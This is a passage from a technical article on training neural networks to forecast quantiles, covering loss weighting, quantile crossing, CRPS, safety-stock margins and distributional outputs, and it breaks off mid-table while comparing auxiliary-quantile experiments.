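Even with equal weights, the levels contribute different amounts to the total loss. For the exponential distribution, the expected pinball loss of a correct quantile is (1 − τ) ln(1/(1 − τ)), which is 0.35 at the median, 0.23 at 0.9, 0.15 at 0.95 and 0.05 at 0.99. In *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021), a paper on insurance claims, Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich recommend weights that make the levels contribute roughly equally, so that the estimates are of similar quality. In the exponential example, the 0.99 level would need about 7.5 times the weight of the median.

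Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon fixed the median's weight at 1, tried several weights for the two upper quantiles, and kept the one that gave the median forecast the lowest squared error on held-out data. With their weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the median would account for about 65% of the total loss in the exponential example. This weighting makes sense if the upper quantiles are there mainly to improve the central forecast. A flood warning service would have reason to repeat the search with a criterion based on the upper quantiles.

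Weights that depend on the outcome are riskier, because they change what the network estimates. Van Gompel and colleagues wanted better forecasts of large imbalances, so they multiplied the loss by 1 + cs², where s is the observed imbalance in standardised units. They averaged 21 networks, with values of c ranging from 0 to 0.1. The most extreme outcomes counted up to 7.2 times as much as those near zero.

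With such weights, the trained output is the value that has a share τ of the *weighted* outcomes below it. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and c is 0.1, the 0.9 output moves from 1.28 to about 1.40, and its coverage rises to 92%. The effect on the Belgian forecasts was probably smaller, because most of the networks used a lower c and the inputs already explain some of the variation. The coverage of the combined forecast was close to the stated levels. Removing the weights slightly improved overall accuracy but made the forecasts of imbalances above 500 megawatts about 4% worse.

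### Keeping large series from dominating

A similar problem arises when one network forecasts many series of different sizes. Wolff and colleagues prove that, if every forecast has the same relative error, the pinball loss gives each series a weight proportional to its size. Suppose the forecasts are 10% too low for a product that sells 10,000 units and for another that sells 10. At τ = 0.9 the losses are 900 and 0.9, so the first product has a thousand times as much influence on training. With squared error, it would have a million times as much.

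This may be what a retailer wants if an error of one unit costs about the same for every product, because the loss then still measures money, as it did for the hospital. But if the model also has to serve small markets and new products, training will give them too little weight. In Amazon's largest dataset, with about 700 million series, only 0.05% of products sold more than 10,000 units in a year, and 64% sold none.

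The usual remedy is to put the series on a common scale. Carriero and colleagues standardise each economic series before it enters the network. Wang and colleagues divide hospital admissions by each state's population so that populous states don't dominate, and these rates did better than raw counts in their exploratory tests. If the scale is known before the forecast, dividing by it doesn't change the quantile that minimises the loss for given inputs. But it does change how closely a network with limited capacity fits each series, and the total loss no longer equals the total cost in money.

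Changing how often each series appears in training can also have side effects. To train its original model, Amazon sampled the largest fifth of products in proportion to their sales and the rest equally often. When Wolff and colleagues extended the proportional sampling to nearly all products, the pinball loss at 0.9 rose by 2.4% overall and by 33% for products with no recent sales. The network had trained on too few of those products and forecast far too much demand for them.

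### Transforming the data and back

Forecasters often train on logarithms or other transformed values so that a few extreme outcomes don't dominate. Quantiles make this easy. If g is strictly increasing, then Y is at or below q exactly when g(Y) is at or below g(q), so

P(g(Y) ≤ g(q)) = P(Y ≤ q).

The τ-quantile of the transformed outcome is therefore the transformed τ-quantile, and reversing the transform recovers the original.

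Unlike a quantile, a mean can change when demand is converted to logarithms and back. For the hospital's ten days, the 0.9 quantile goes from 10 to ln 11 and back to 10. Mean demand is 5 units, but the mean of ln(1 + demand) is 1.40, which converts back to e^1.40 − 1, or about 3.1 units. A network trained with squared error on logarithms would therefore forecast too little on average unless someone corrected its forecasts afterwards.

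Wen and colleagues use this property in their foundation model. They subtract the mean of the visible part of a series, divide by its standard deviation, and apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is almost linear near zero and grows like a logarithm further out. A value 10 standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0, and one 100 standard deviations above becomes 5.3. After the network forecasts the quantiles, the program reverses these steps. The mean and standard deviation exclude future values because including them would leak information about the answer.

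The same property explains the class of losses that Gneiting described. Fissler and colleagues describe its members as pinball losses applied to an increasing transform of the outcomes and forecasts. Training on logarithms thus targets the same quantile as training on raw values. With finite data the two can still give different forecasts, because the transform shrinks large errors relative to small ones. Converting forecasts back to the original scale can also magnify small errors. In the foundation model, for example, an error of 0.1 at a transformed value of 3.0 moves the forecast from 10.0 to 11.1 standard deviations.

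### When quantiles cross

A higher quantile level should never have a lower forecast, but the total loss doesn't prevent it. Suppose the hospital forecasts demand from the number of planned operations, x, and separate fits give 2 + x for the median and 5 + 0.6x for the 0.9 quantile. With 5 operations, the forecasts are 7 and 8 units. With 10, they are 12 and 11, which is impossible because demand can't have a 50% chance of being at or below 12 and a 90% chance of being at or below 11. This error is called quantile crossing, and a planner who chose the 0.9 forecast to be cautious would plan for fewer units than the median forecast.

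The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs, so that a median of 12 and a 0.9 quantile of 11 become 11 and 12. Wang and colleagues reorder their quantiles this way when necessary. Sorting can't increase the sum of the pinball losses if the levels have equal weights. Each loss equals τ(y − q), plus q − y if q exceeds y. Swapping two forecasts doesn't change the total of the q − y terms. If levels τ₁ < τ₂ have forecasts a > b, the swap lowers the total of the τ(y − q) terms by (τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b). In the hospital example, this reduction is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, whatever the demand.

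This guarantee doesn't hold with unequal weights. If the median has a weight of 1, the 0.9 quantile has a weight of 0.5, and demand is 15, sorting raises the weighted loss from 3.30 to 3.35. Sorting also happens after training, so it doesn't correct whatever caused the forecasts to cross.

A network can instead build the order into its quantile head. Fissler and colleagues let the network predict the lower quantile and a positive amount to add to it. For outcomes that are always positive, they also propose predicting the upper quantile and multiplying it by a fraction between 0 and 1. Wen and colleagues extend the additive version to 99 levels. Their network predicts a starting value b and a number δ for each level, and the k-th quantile is

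q_k = b + (1/99) × the sum of softplus(δ_j) for j = 1 to k,

where softplus(δ) = ln(1 + e^δ) is positive for every δ. Crossing is then impossible, and because the reverse transform is increasing, the quantiles stay in order on the original scale too. The disadvantage is that the outputs depend on each other. Changing b moves all 99 quantiles, and changing an early increment moves every quantile above it.

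Shared layers alone may also make crossing less common, since all levels start from the same features, but they don't rule it out. With linear outputs, the difference between two quantiles is a linear function of the features, which can be negative for some inputs. Van Gompel and colleagues saw no crossing in their forecasts, so they left out both a constraint on the network and a penalty for crossing. They didn't compare their network with separate networks for each level, so this is only weak evidence for shared layers. The lack of crossing also doesn't show that the quantiles are accurate, since they can be in the right order and all be too low.

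### The link to the continuous ranked probability score

Users of a multi-quantile forecast need a way to judge all its levels together. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predictive distribution with the outcome. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, the score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast puts all its probability on one value, the score is the absolute error.

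The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. Consider the levels whose quantiles lie below the outcome. Each has a loss of τ(y − q_τ), which is τ times the length of the interval from q_τ to y. A point x below y lies in this interval for every level up to F(x). Adding up τ over those levels gives

∫₀^F(x) τ dτ = F(x)²/2,

which is half of what the point x contributes to the CRPS. For a point above y, the same argument gives (1 − F(x))²/2, again half its contribution. Therefore

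CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L_τ(y, q_τ) dτ.

Averaging twice the pinball loss over an evenly spaced grid of levels approximates this integral, so training on such a grid comes close to training on the CRPS. If the forecast is uniform between 0 and 10 and the outcome is 5, the exact CRPS is 0.833. The nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 give 0.889, and 99 levels give 0.841. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark on which Wen and colleagues tested their model, uses the same approximation, divided by the average size of the outcomes.

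The nine quantile levels in the Belgian forecast are unevenly spaced. Six are at or below 0.1 or at or above 0.9, so a simple average across the levels would give the tails too much weight. Van Gompel and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve through the nine quantiles and integrated the score numerically.

The CRPS gives equal weight to every quantile level, as if the forecast's users needed levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a tenth of those users would have a cost ratio above 9, which corresponds to a level above 0.9. For a correct exponential forecast, levels above 0.9 contribute less than 6% of the expected score, so a model can have an excellent CRPS and still give those users poor forecasts.

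### From early quantile networks to foundation models

Neural networks have estimated quantiles for decades. In 2000 James Taylor used one to forecast the distribution of financial returns over several periods. Wolff and colleagues trace a later line of demand forecasters from MQCNN, a 2017 convolutional network that forecasts many time steps at once. MQTransformer (2020) added attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input, to make forecasts less erratic. SPADE (2024) treats demand peaks separately. Its successor, SPADE-S, lowered the pinball loss on three datasets by 2.2% to 6.6% at the 0.9 quantile and by 0.8% to 2.0% at the median. The baselines, SPADE and MQTransformer, also forecast quantiles, so these gains probably come from changes in the network and the handling of sparse series rather than from the use of quantiles.

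The first Chronos foundation model, published in 2024, divided possible values into bins and predicted one bin after another, much as a language model predicts words. Chronos-2 replaced this with a quantile head in 2025. The method also works in a much smaller model, MACROCAST, which has one million parameters against 120 million for Chronos-2. MACROCAST produces its nine quantiles with a linear function of a shared internal state. In a test that used only data available at the time of each forecast, it beat a simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its last value, for roughly 80% of combinations of series and forecast horizon.

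Wen and colleagues found that a standard transformer with a quantile head was statistically indistinguishable from the leading foundation models on GIFT-Eval's 97 test cases. Accuracy depended heavily on the training data, the length of the visible history and whether long blocks of data were hidden during training. But they kept the quantile head in every version, so their experiments can't show whether a different kind of output would have done better.

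## The case for forecasting the mean or the whole distribution first

A forecaster can also leave costs out of training and estimate only what demand might be. The planner then uses the costs to decide what to do. Gneiting argues that because the future is uncertain, a forecast ought to be a probability distribution. Anyone who needs a single number can then choose the one with the lowest expected loss under that distribution, which for the hospital's costs is the 0.9 quantile. If the price of blood changes, the planner can choose a new number using the same forecast.

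Forecasters commonly either predict a mean or median and add a safety margin, or predict the whole distribution. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed time-series foundation models and found that two-thirds produce only a single number or the parameters of a distribution for each time step.

### A mean plus a safety margin

Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the planner provides μ + zσ. The probability that this is enough is

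P(Y ≤ μ + zσ) = P((Y − μ)/σ ≤ z) = Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below z. To provide the τ-quantile, the planner picks the z for which Φ(z) = τ. That is 1.28 at a level of 0.9, 1.64 at 0.95 and 2.33 at 0.99. The mean plus the margin is then exactly the quantile that a perfect pinball-trained network would output. This holds only if the mean is right, the errors are normal, and σ is the correct standard deviation for the case at hand.

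Demand on the hospital's ten days has a standard deviation of 5.3 units, so the rule gives 5 + 1.28 × 5.3 = 11.8 units at the 0.9 level. This is a good answer, since any value from 10 to 18 is a 0.9 quantile of those days. At the 0.1 level, however, the same rule gives −1.8 units, which shows that demand isn't normally distributed.

Stock-keepers call the margin safety stock. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) describes a consumer goods company that sets it with the textbook formula zσ√L, where σ is the standard deviation of the weekly forecast errors and L is the delivery time in weeks. If weekly errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, their variances add, so the total error over L weeks has a variance of Lσ² and a standard deviation of σ√L.

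The textbook formula gives the wrong margin when errors persist from week to week. About half of the 153 products in the analysis had strongly correlated successive errors, with an average correlation of 0.35 in that group. If that correlation decays geometrically, to 0.35² after two weeks and so on, the standard deviation over four weeks is 2.58σ rather than the formula's 2σ, and the textbook margin is 23% too small. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a simulation study of safety stock, avoids this error by measuring the variance of the accumulated errors directly.

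### When the spread changes

A fixed margin does worse when some days are less predictable than others. Suppose half the hospital's days are quiet and half are busy. Mean demand is 20 units on both, but the standard deviation is 2 on quiet days and 6 on busy ones. A planner who pools all the days gets a standard deviation of √((4 + 36)/2) = 4.5 and adds a margin of 5.7 units every day. The table compares this with a margin of 1.28 times each type of day's own standard deviation, which gives 90% coverage on both. Costs are again 900 euros for each missing unit and 100 for each spare one.

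| Day | Fixed margin | Coverage with fixed margin | Expected cost with fixed margin (euros) | Matched margin | Expected cost with matched margin (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5.7 | 99.8% | 574 | 2.6 | 351 |
| Busy | 5.7 | 83.0% | 1,117 | 7.7 | 1,053 |
| Average | 5.7 | 91.4% | 846 | 5.1 | 702 |

The fixed margin costs 20% more, mostly because of blood wasted on quiet days. It also leaves the hospital short on 17% of busy days. Overall coverage is 91%, so a planner who checked only that figure would not notice either problem.

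Varying spread seems to be common in practice. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found that, for 47% of the 153 products, the variance of the errors depended on the size of the forecast. The company already allowed for this by setting its safety stock at a fixed number of days' forecast sales, so the stock doubled whenever the forecast did. That is too much if the errors grow more slowly than sales. The researchers instead estimated the spread for each product as √(a + b × forecast), with a and b fitted to past errors. When a is zero, doubling the forecast raises the safety stock by only 41%.

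In a simulation, a method that combined this scaling with three other changes cut average inventory by 9.9%, with no statistically significant fall in the share of demand met. The scaling helped only in some cases, and more where the variance depended strongly on the forecast. A safety margin can therefore adapt to conditions, but this requires modelling the spread as well as the mean.

### Simple, stable and additive

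A margin is attractive mainly because it's easy to understand and change. A planner can keep an existing forecasting system, look at the size of past errors, and choose z. If shortages become more expensive, the planner can raise z without retraining the model.

A mean and a standard deviation are also easier to estimate than a high quantile. With n normally distributed records, the standard error of μ + zσ is about σ√((1 + z²/2)/n). The standard error of the sample quantile is √(τ(1 − τ)/n)/f, where f is the density at the quantile. At the 0.9 level the two are 1.35σ/√n and 1.71σ/√n, so the sample quantile needs 1.6 times as many records for the same precision. At 0.99 it needs 3.8 times as many. The sample quantile is less precise because it does not depend on how far away the records above and below it lie.

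Means also add up, so a region's mean demand is the sum of its hospitals' means, however their demands are related. Quantiles generally don't add up. If two hospitals have independent, normally distributed demand with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 4, the 0.9 quantile is 15.1 for each and the two sum to 30.3. The 0.9 quantile of total demand is only 27.2, because demand is rarely high at both hospitals on the same day. A regional blood bank that added the hospitals' quantiles would hold three units too many. Medians don't add up for skewed outcomes either. Two independent exponential outcomes with a mean of 1 each have a median of 0.69, but the median of their total is 1.68.

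### Training a network to output a distribution

A network can learn the spread along with the mean. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes two ways for a network to produce a probabilistic forecast. It can output selected quantiles or the parameters of a probability distribution. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) trained Amazon's DeepAR, a well-known example of the second approach, on many related series at once.

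For a normal distribution, the last layer turns the network's features h into two numbers:

μ = a·h + b and σ = softplus(c·h + d).

The softplus keeps σ positive. Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives the loss

ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second term grows when an error is large relative to σ. The first term grows with σ, which keeps the network from lowering the loss by making σ arbitrarily large. The derivative of the loss is −(y − μ)/σ² with respect to μ and 1/σ − (y − μ)²/σ³ with respect to σ. If the mean is right, the derivative with respect to σ averages to zero when σ² equals the average squared error.

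Suppose the forecast for the hospital is μ = 5 and σ = 4. If demand turns out to be 18, the slopes for μ and σ are −0.81 and −2.39, so training raises both. If demand is 6, the slopes are −0.06 and +0.23, so the mean hardly moves and σ shrinks, which means that even an ordinary day changes the estimate of the tail. The quantile at any level is μ + zσ, which is 10.1 at the 0.9 level. As before, this adds a safety margin to the mean, but the network learns a separate spread for each input, so it can give busy days a larger margin than quiet ones.

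The Student-t distribution allows for more extreme outcomes. It has a centre μ, a scale s and a third parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, and a smaller ν gives heavier tails. For a fixed ν, the loss is

ln s + ((ν + 1)/2) ln(1 + (y − μ)²/(νs²))

plus a constant. Large errors enter through a logarithm, so a single outlier moves the forecast much less than it would with a normal distribution. The quantile is μ plus s times the standard Student-t quantile at that level. For ν = 3, the multiplier is 1.64 at the 0.9 level and 4.54 at 0.99.

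Salinas and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution for counts such as units sold, which can't be negative. Its variance is μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α is a shape parameter. With the mean and variance of the hospital's ten days, its 0.9 quantile is 12 units, almost the same as under the normal rule. Its 0.99 quantile is 24 units, compared with 17 under the normal rule, and ten days of records are too few to show which is right.

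### Sampled futures

Some distributions have no simple formula for their quantiles, and a forecast several steps ahead depends on what happens in between. DeepAR handles both problems by sampling. It draws a value from the first day's distribution, feeds it back into the network as though it had happened, and draws the next day's value from the resulting distribution. Repeating this process many times produces a collection of possible futures.

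To get a 0.9 quantile for a given day from 1,000 simulated futures, the user sorts that day's values and takes the 900th. The same futures also give quantiles for a week's total, which separate daily quantiles can't provide without further assumptions.

Estimating quantiles by sampling futures takes computing time, especially at high levels. With 100 futures, only the largest one or two values determine the 0.99 quantile, and the probability that the outcome stays below the estimate typically varies by about one percentage point from one batch to the next. Reducing that variation to a tenth of a point takes 10,000 futures. More sampling reduces only this random error, so the quantile will still be wrong if the network's distribution is wrong.

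### Any level on request

A fitted distribution suits users whose costs differ or aren't known yet. The same forecast gives the 0.9 quantile for a cost ratio of 9 and the 0.995 quantile for a ratio of 199. The quantiles can't cross, and they change smoothly from one level to the next.

A quantile head is less flexible than a model that predicts a whole distribution. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a quantile head's estimates beyond the trained levels are unreliable without retraining. A predicted distribution gives the 0.99 quantile, or any other, without retraining. In one sense, its 0.99 estimate also uses more data, because all the training outcomes help to estimate σ.

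Most of those outcomes lie near the middle, though, and any tail estimate based on them depends on the distribution shape the forecaster assumed. Supporters of direct quantile training object to this assumption in particular.

### When the assumed shape is wrong

The table gives the quantiles of three distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. Each entry is the number of standard deviations above the mean.

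| Level | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.62 | 3.61 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 5.90 | 5.91 |

At the 0.9 level the shapes differ by about a third of a standard deviation, and the normal and exponential nearly agree. At 0.999 they differ by 2.8 standard deviations, so a forecaster who gets the mean and the spread exactly right can be far off in the tail. A heavier tail doesn't always require a larger margin. For the same standard deviation, the margin under the Student-t is smaller than under the normal at 0.9 and larger at 0.99.

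Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found that a good overall fit evidently didn't guarantee a usable tail. They fitted distributions to each product's errors and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that weighs overall fit against complexity. They wanted enough stock to meet 98% of demand. Several distributions, particularly the Weibull, Cauchy and lognormal, required stock far beyond any error the company had recorded, while the gamma gave too little protection. The researchers discarded all of these and kept the beta, normal and logistic distributions.

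Theory supports each side under different conditions. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three ways to turn data into a decision:

- fit a family of distributions by maximum likelihood, then choose the decision with the lowest expected cost
- fit the same family, but choose the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on past data
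- assume no family and choose the decision that would have cost least on past data, which for the newsvendor is the sample quantile

They judged each method by its regret, the expected cost above that of the best possible decision. If the family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, maximum likelihood has the lowest regret and the method without a family has the highest. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the order reverses. The regret of the method without a family still shrinks to zero, but the regret of the other two can level off above zero.

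For example, the 0.95 quantile of an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 is 3.00. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 2.64, and more data won't close the gap. With 1,000 records, the normal estimate is typically off by 0.37 and the sample quantile by 0.14. With only a few dozen records, the two are about equally accurate because the sample quantile is so noisy.

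In practice, most assumed distribution families are neither exactly right nor badly wrong. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, studied the case where the family's error is about as large as the noise in the data. Maximum likelihood then has the lowest variance and the largest bias, while the method that assumes no family has the highest variance and the smallest bias, and either can perform better. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, also found that likelihood fitting can be better when the family is nearly right. But *Collective Wisdom* (2025) points out for the newsvendor problem that it is hard to know beforehand whether the family is right, so a planner may struggle to use this advice.

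The 2023 and *Bias-Variance* results also assume that a single set of parameters is best. Large neural networks usually have many equivalent sets, so the theorems are a useful guide for them but aren't guaranteed to hold.

Experiments with neural networks suggest that the choice of distribution matters, but that a flexible one may be good enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained different output layers on the same foundation models. Quantile, Student-t and mixture outputs had similarly accurate coverage, and only the normal distribution was significantly worse. But the main measure used levels from 0.1 to 0.9, where distributions differ least. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) tested three distributions for products that sell only occasionally, and found that the Tweedie, a family with flexible tails, was best at the 0.99 level. In other cases, it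 recommends choosing the distribution by testing it on held-out data at the levels that matter to the user. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compared a single-number output, a normal distribution and a mixture of four normals on monthly financial returns, and concluded that the output layer matters more than the rest of the network.

### Why Toto changed its output layer

The chosen distribution also has to allow stable training. Toto is a family of foundation models from Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Its data include error rates and response times, which can stay near zero for hours and then jump. In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) report that they first tried a mixture of normal distributions for Toto 1.0, but extreme outliers made training unstable. They switched to a mixture of 24 Student-t distributions and kept the degrees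 of freedom, ν, above 2 so that each had a finite variance. In their tests, the mixture gave better forecasts than a single Student-t.

Likelihood training has another weakness with mixtures. One component can centre on a single outcome and shrink its scale towards zero, so that the density there grows without limit and the loss improves even though the forecast is useless. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues combined two losses, giving the likelihood a weight of 0.57 and the error of the predicted mean a weight of 0.43.

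This worked for a model with 151 million parameters. Toto 2.0, released in June 2026, has up to 2.5 billion. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Toto 2.0* that as they moved to larger models and more varied data, the mixture became numerically unstable when the network's internal values were large and diverged when predictions approached zero. They replaced it with a quantile head that outputs nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and trained it with the pinball loss.

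The loss formulas suggest why this helped. For a Student-t with ν = 3 and scale s, the slope of the loss with respect to the centre can reach 1.15/s, or 115 when s = 0.01. For a normal distribution with σ = 0.01, an error of 1 gives a slope of 10,000. The slope of the pinball loss always lies between −τ and 1 − τ, and its formula never divides by a predicted scale.

A drawback of bounded slopes is that they show the direction of an error but not its size. Khwaja and colleagues argue that this made AdamW, the optimiser used to train Toto 1.0, less effective. They replaced it for most of the network with NorMuon, which rescales updates neuron by neuron.

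The 22-million-parameter version of Toto 2.0 matched Toto 1.0 with about a seventh of the parameters. But the developers had also changed the training data, the optimiser and the way the model forecasts several steps ahead, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the quantile head. Their experience is good evidence that a Student-t mixture can be hard to train at scale, but it provides little evidence about which output is more accurate when both train properly.

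The change also made Toto somewhat less flexible. A user with a cost ratio of 19 could get a 0.95 quantile from Toto 1.0 by drawing enough samples. Toto 2.0's highest quantile is 0.9, so the same user has to extrapolate or retrain the quantile head.

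## Does learning upper quantiles improve the median forecast?

Even forecasters who want only a single central number may benefit from training on several quantile levels. In the Dutch rainfall study, the median forecasts from a multi-quantile network beat the forecasts of networks trained only on squared or absolute error. Other experiments show smaller gains, and some show losses.

### The Dutch rainfall experiment

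Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon used about 420,000 radar maps of the Netherlands, recorded every five minutes from 2016 to 2019 with cells of about one square kilometre. Each sample had 90 minutes of input and 60 minutes to forecast. They kept only samples in which rain covered at least half the cells at the end of the forecast hour, which left 5,734 training samples from 2016 to 2018 and 1,557 test samples from 2019.

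They trained SmaAt-UNet with squared error, with absolute error, and with the pinball loss at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 (weighted 1, 0.5 and 0.5). Apart from the loss, only the number of output maps differed. The table shows the test errors averaged over all cells and time steps.

| Training loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0151 | 0.0424 |
| Absolute error | 0.0161 | 0.0348 |
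| Pinball loss at three levels (median output) | 0.0138 | 0.0345 |

The multi-quantile median had an 8.6% lower squared error than the network trained on squared error. Compared with the network trained on absolute error, its squared error was 14.3% lower and its absolute error 0.8% lower.

### Why a median shouldn't win on squared error

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, squared-error training finds the mean. A forecast q that differs from the mean does worse, because its expected squared error is

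variance + (q − mean)².

For an exponential outcome with a mean of 1, the variance is 1, so a perfect mean forecast has a mean squared error of 1. A perfect median forecast of 0.69 has an error of 1.09, which is 9% higher. The median forecast should do worse whenever the mean and median differ, so its better score in the rainfall study must come from the limited data, the way training searches for a minimum, or the layers that the quantile levels share.

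Squared-error training can work poorly when data are limited, because the slope of the loss grows with the size of the error and a few cloudbursts can dominate the updates. Similarly, Chi and colleagues' least-squares forecasts of unemployment became erratic after the COVID-19 outbreak, while their pinball-loss forecasts stayed plausible. But absolute-error training is just as robust to outliers, and it had the highest squared error in the rainfall study, so robustness alone can't explain the result.

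Comparing the absolute-error network with the multi-quantile network is more informative, because both try to forecast the median. The multi-quantile network improves absolute error, which measures how well they do that, by only 0.8%. Its much larger improvement in squared error could be partly because its median output is too high. In the exponential example, raising the forecast from 0.69 to 0.80 lowers the squared error by 5% and raises the absolute error by only 0.8%, even though 55% of outcomes then fall below the forecast.

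The shared layers could cause such a shift. If the network had to give the same number for all three levels, the weighted loss would be lowest at the 0.71 quantile, the weighted average of the levels. In practice, a quantile head has a separate constant for each level, which should correct the shift on average but may leave some of it in heavy rain, where errors are largest. A shift is probably not the whole explanation, because the absolute error also fell slightly. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon don't report how many outcomes fell below the median output, which would help settle this.

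### Upper quantiles as auxiliary tasks

Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that the upper quantiles act as auxiliary tasks, which are trained mainly to improve the network's shared layers. Suppose a cell has a 30% chance of rain. The median is zero whether that rain would be drizzle or a cloudburst, so training on the median alone does little to teach the network the difference. The 0.9 quantile is much higher for a cloudburst, so the network has to learn the signs of a growing storm to predict it. Learning those signs might then improve the median forecast in cells where rain is likely.

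They offer this as a likely explanation and didn't test it. The closest test comes from robotics. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a robot controller to predict 21 quantiles of each movement, from 0.025 to 0.975, and had the robot carry out the median. They measured how often it completed LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks:

- 97.5% of attempts succeeded when they trained only the median.
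- 98.7% succeeded when the other levels could change the shared features but not the median output directly.
- 99.3% succeeded when the other levels could do both.

So about two-thirds of the gain came through the shared features. This supports the auxiliary-task explanation, since the levels in the rainfall network also affect each other only through shared layers. But the shared features added about one success per hundred attempts, and Wang and colleagues note that task success doesn't measure how close a forecast is to the true median.

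The rest of the gain depends on how the robot controller builds its other quantiles, by adding positive gaps to the median or subtracting them from it, which the rainfall network does not do. An error at any level therefore also moves the median. Wang and colleagues prove that this can make the median's updates less noisy. Suppose the levels are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the gaps are fixed. An outcome above or below all three quantiles pushes them in the same direction, while the pushes from an outcome between them partly cancel. For exponential outcomes, the variance of the median's updates is 18% lower than with the median alone, if both methods correct errors equally fast on average.

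The theorem covers only levels that are close to the median and symmetric around it. With the rainfall study's levels and weights, the same calculation gives nearly 16% more variance. Outcomes above the 0.95 quantile are rare, but each one pushes the forecast up almost three times as hard as it would with the median alone. If the upper quantiles did improve the rainfall median, they probably did so through better features rather than steadier updates.

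### How far to trust the rainfall gain

Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon tuned the multi-quantile network's weight on the upper levels using the median's squared error on held-out data. The other two networks had no comparable setting to tune. This gave the multi-quantile network an advantage on squared error, where it also showed its largest gain over the absolute-error network.

Chance could also have affected the results. They trained each version five times, tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, and didn't report how much the runs differed. If test errors typically vary by 5% from run to run, two equally good methods could easily differ by 5% to 7% after this selection, so an 8.6% gain would be weak evidence and a 0.8% gain would be almost none. If runs vary by only 1%, the 8.6% gain is too large to come from random variation in training, although a different test year could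 still change it.

The choice of scenes also limits the result. A forecaster can't know whether rain will cover half the country in an hour, so nobody could apply this filter in practice. In drier scenes the median is zero in most cells, and any gain there could be much smaller.

### Taxis, traffic and linear networks

In *Beyond expectation*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2018) tested the idea on other data by comparing one network trained to output the mean and several quantiles with separate networks for each. Both approaches used squared error for the mean, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding quantiles better than the rainfall study does. However, it tests the mean, not the median, and the quantiles lie on both sides of the centre.

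They used three datasets: 133 measurements from motorcycle crash tests; Manhattan taxi pickups, forecast an hour ahead; and traffic speeds on nine Copenhagen road segments, forecast five minutes ahead. For taxis and traffic, they trained on three months of data and tested on two. The table gives the root mean squared error of the mean forecast, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Data | Mean trained alone | Mean trained with quantiles | Reduction |
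|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 0.520 (0.010) | 0.515 (0.009) | 1.0% |
| Taxi | 8.580 (0.056) | 8.528 (0.037) | 0.6% |
| Traffic | 3.583 (0.005) | 3.557 (0.004) | 0.7% |

The taxi and traffic gains are statistically significant but small. They are roughly twice as large when measured by squared error, at between 1% and 2%, but still far below the 8.6% in the rainfall study. The total pinball loss of the quantiles got worse by 0.2% for taxis and 0.1% for traffic.

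Rodrigues and Pereira attribute the better mean estimates to extra information about the distribution and to regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit the quirks of its training data. When they trained a more flexible network for longer on the motorcycle data, the test loss of the separate networks began to rise while their training loss kept falling. The joint network didn't overfit in this way. That suggests adding quantiles may help most when data are scarce.

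*Auxiliary Quantile Forecasting with Linear Networks* (Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme, 2022) made the median the main task and added up to about a thousand other quantile tasks at randomly drawn levels. Together, the extra levels had half the median's weight. The network also had to reconstruct its input. Across nine datasets, each with four forecast lengths, the best of the paper's three models had an average absolute error 1.2% lower than the best earlier model. It did better in 32 of the 36 cases, but its error was 18% higher for exchange rates 720 steps ahead.

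This is weak evidence that auxiliary quantiles help. The closest baselines were linear networks trained on squared error, so a model trained on the median alone should have an advantage on absolute error. Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme also used validation data to choose the number of levels for each case, and didn't report separate results for a median-only model.

### Experiments with no gain or a loss

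In *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021), Narayan, Wang and colleagues at Google made the more direct comparison by training the same kind of model on the median alone, on three quantile levels together, or on all levels between 0 and 1. They used deep lattice networks, which take the quantile level as an input and can't produce crossing quantiles. The table shows the change in the median's pinball loss relative to training on the median alone, where negative numbers are improvements.

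| Data | Training examples | Three levels | With three levels | With all levels |
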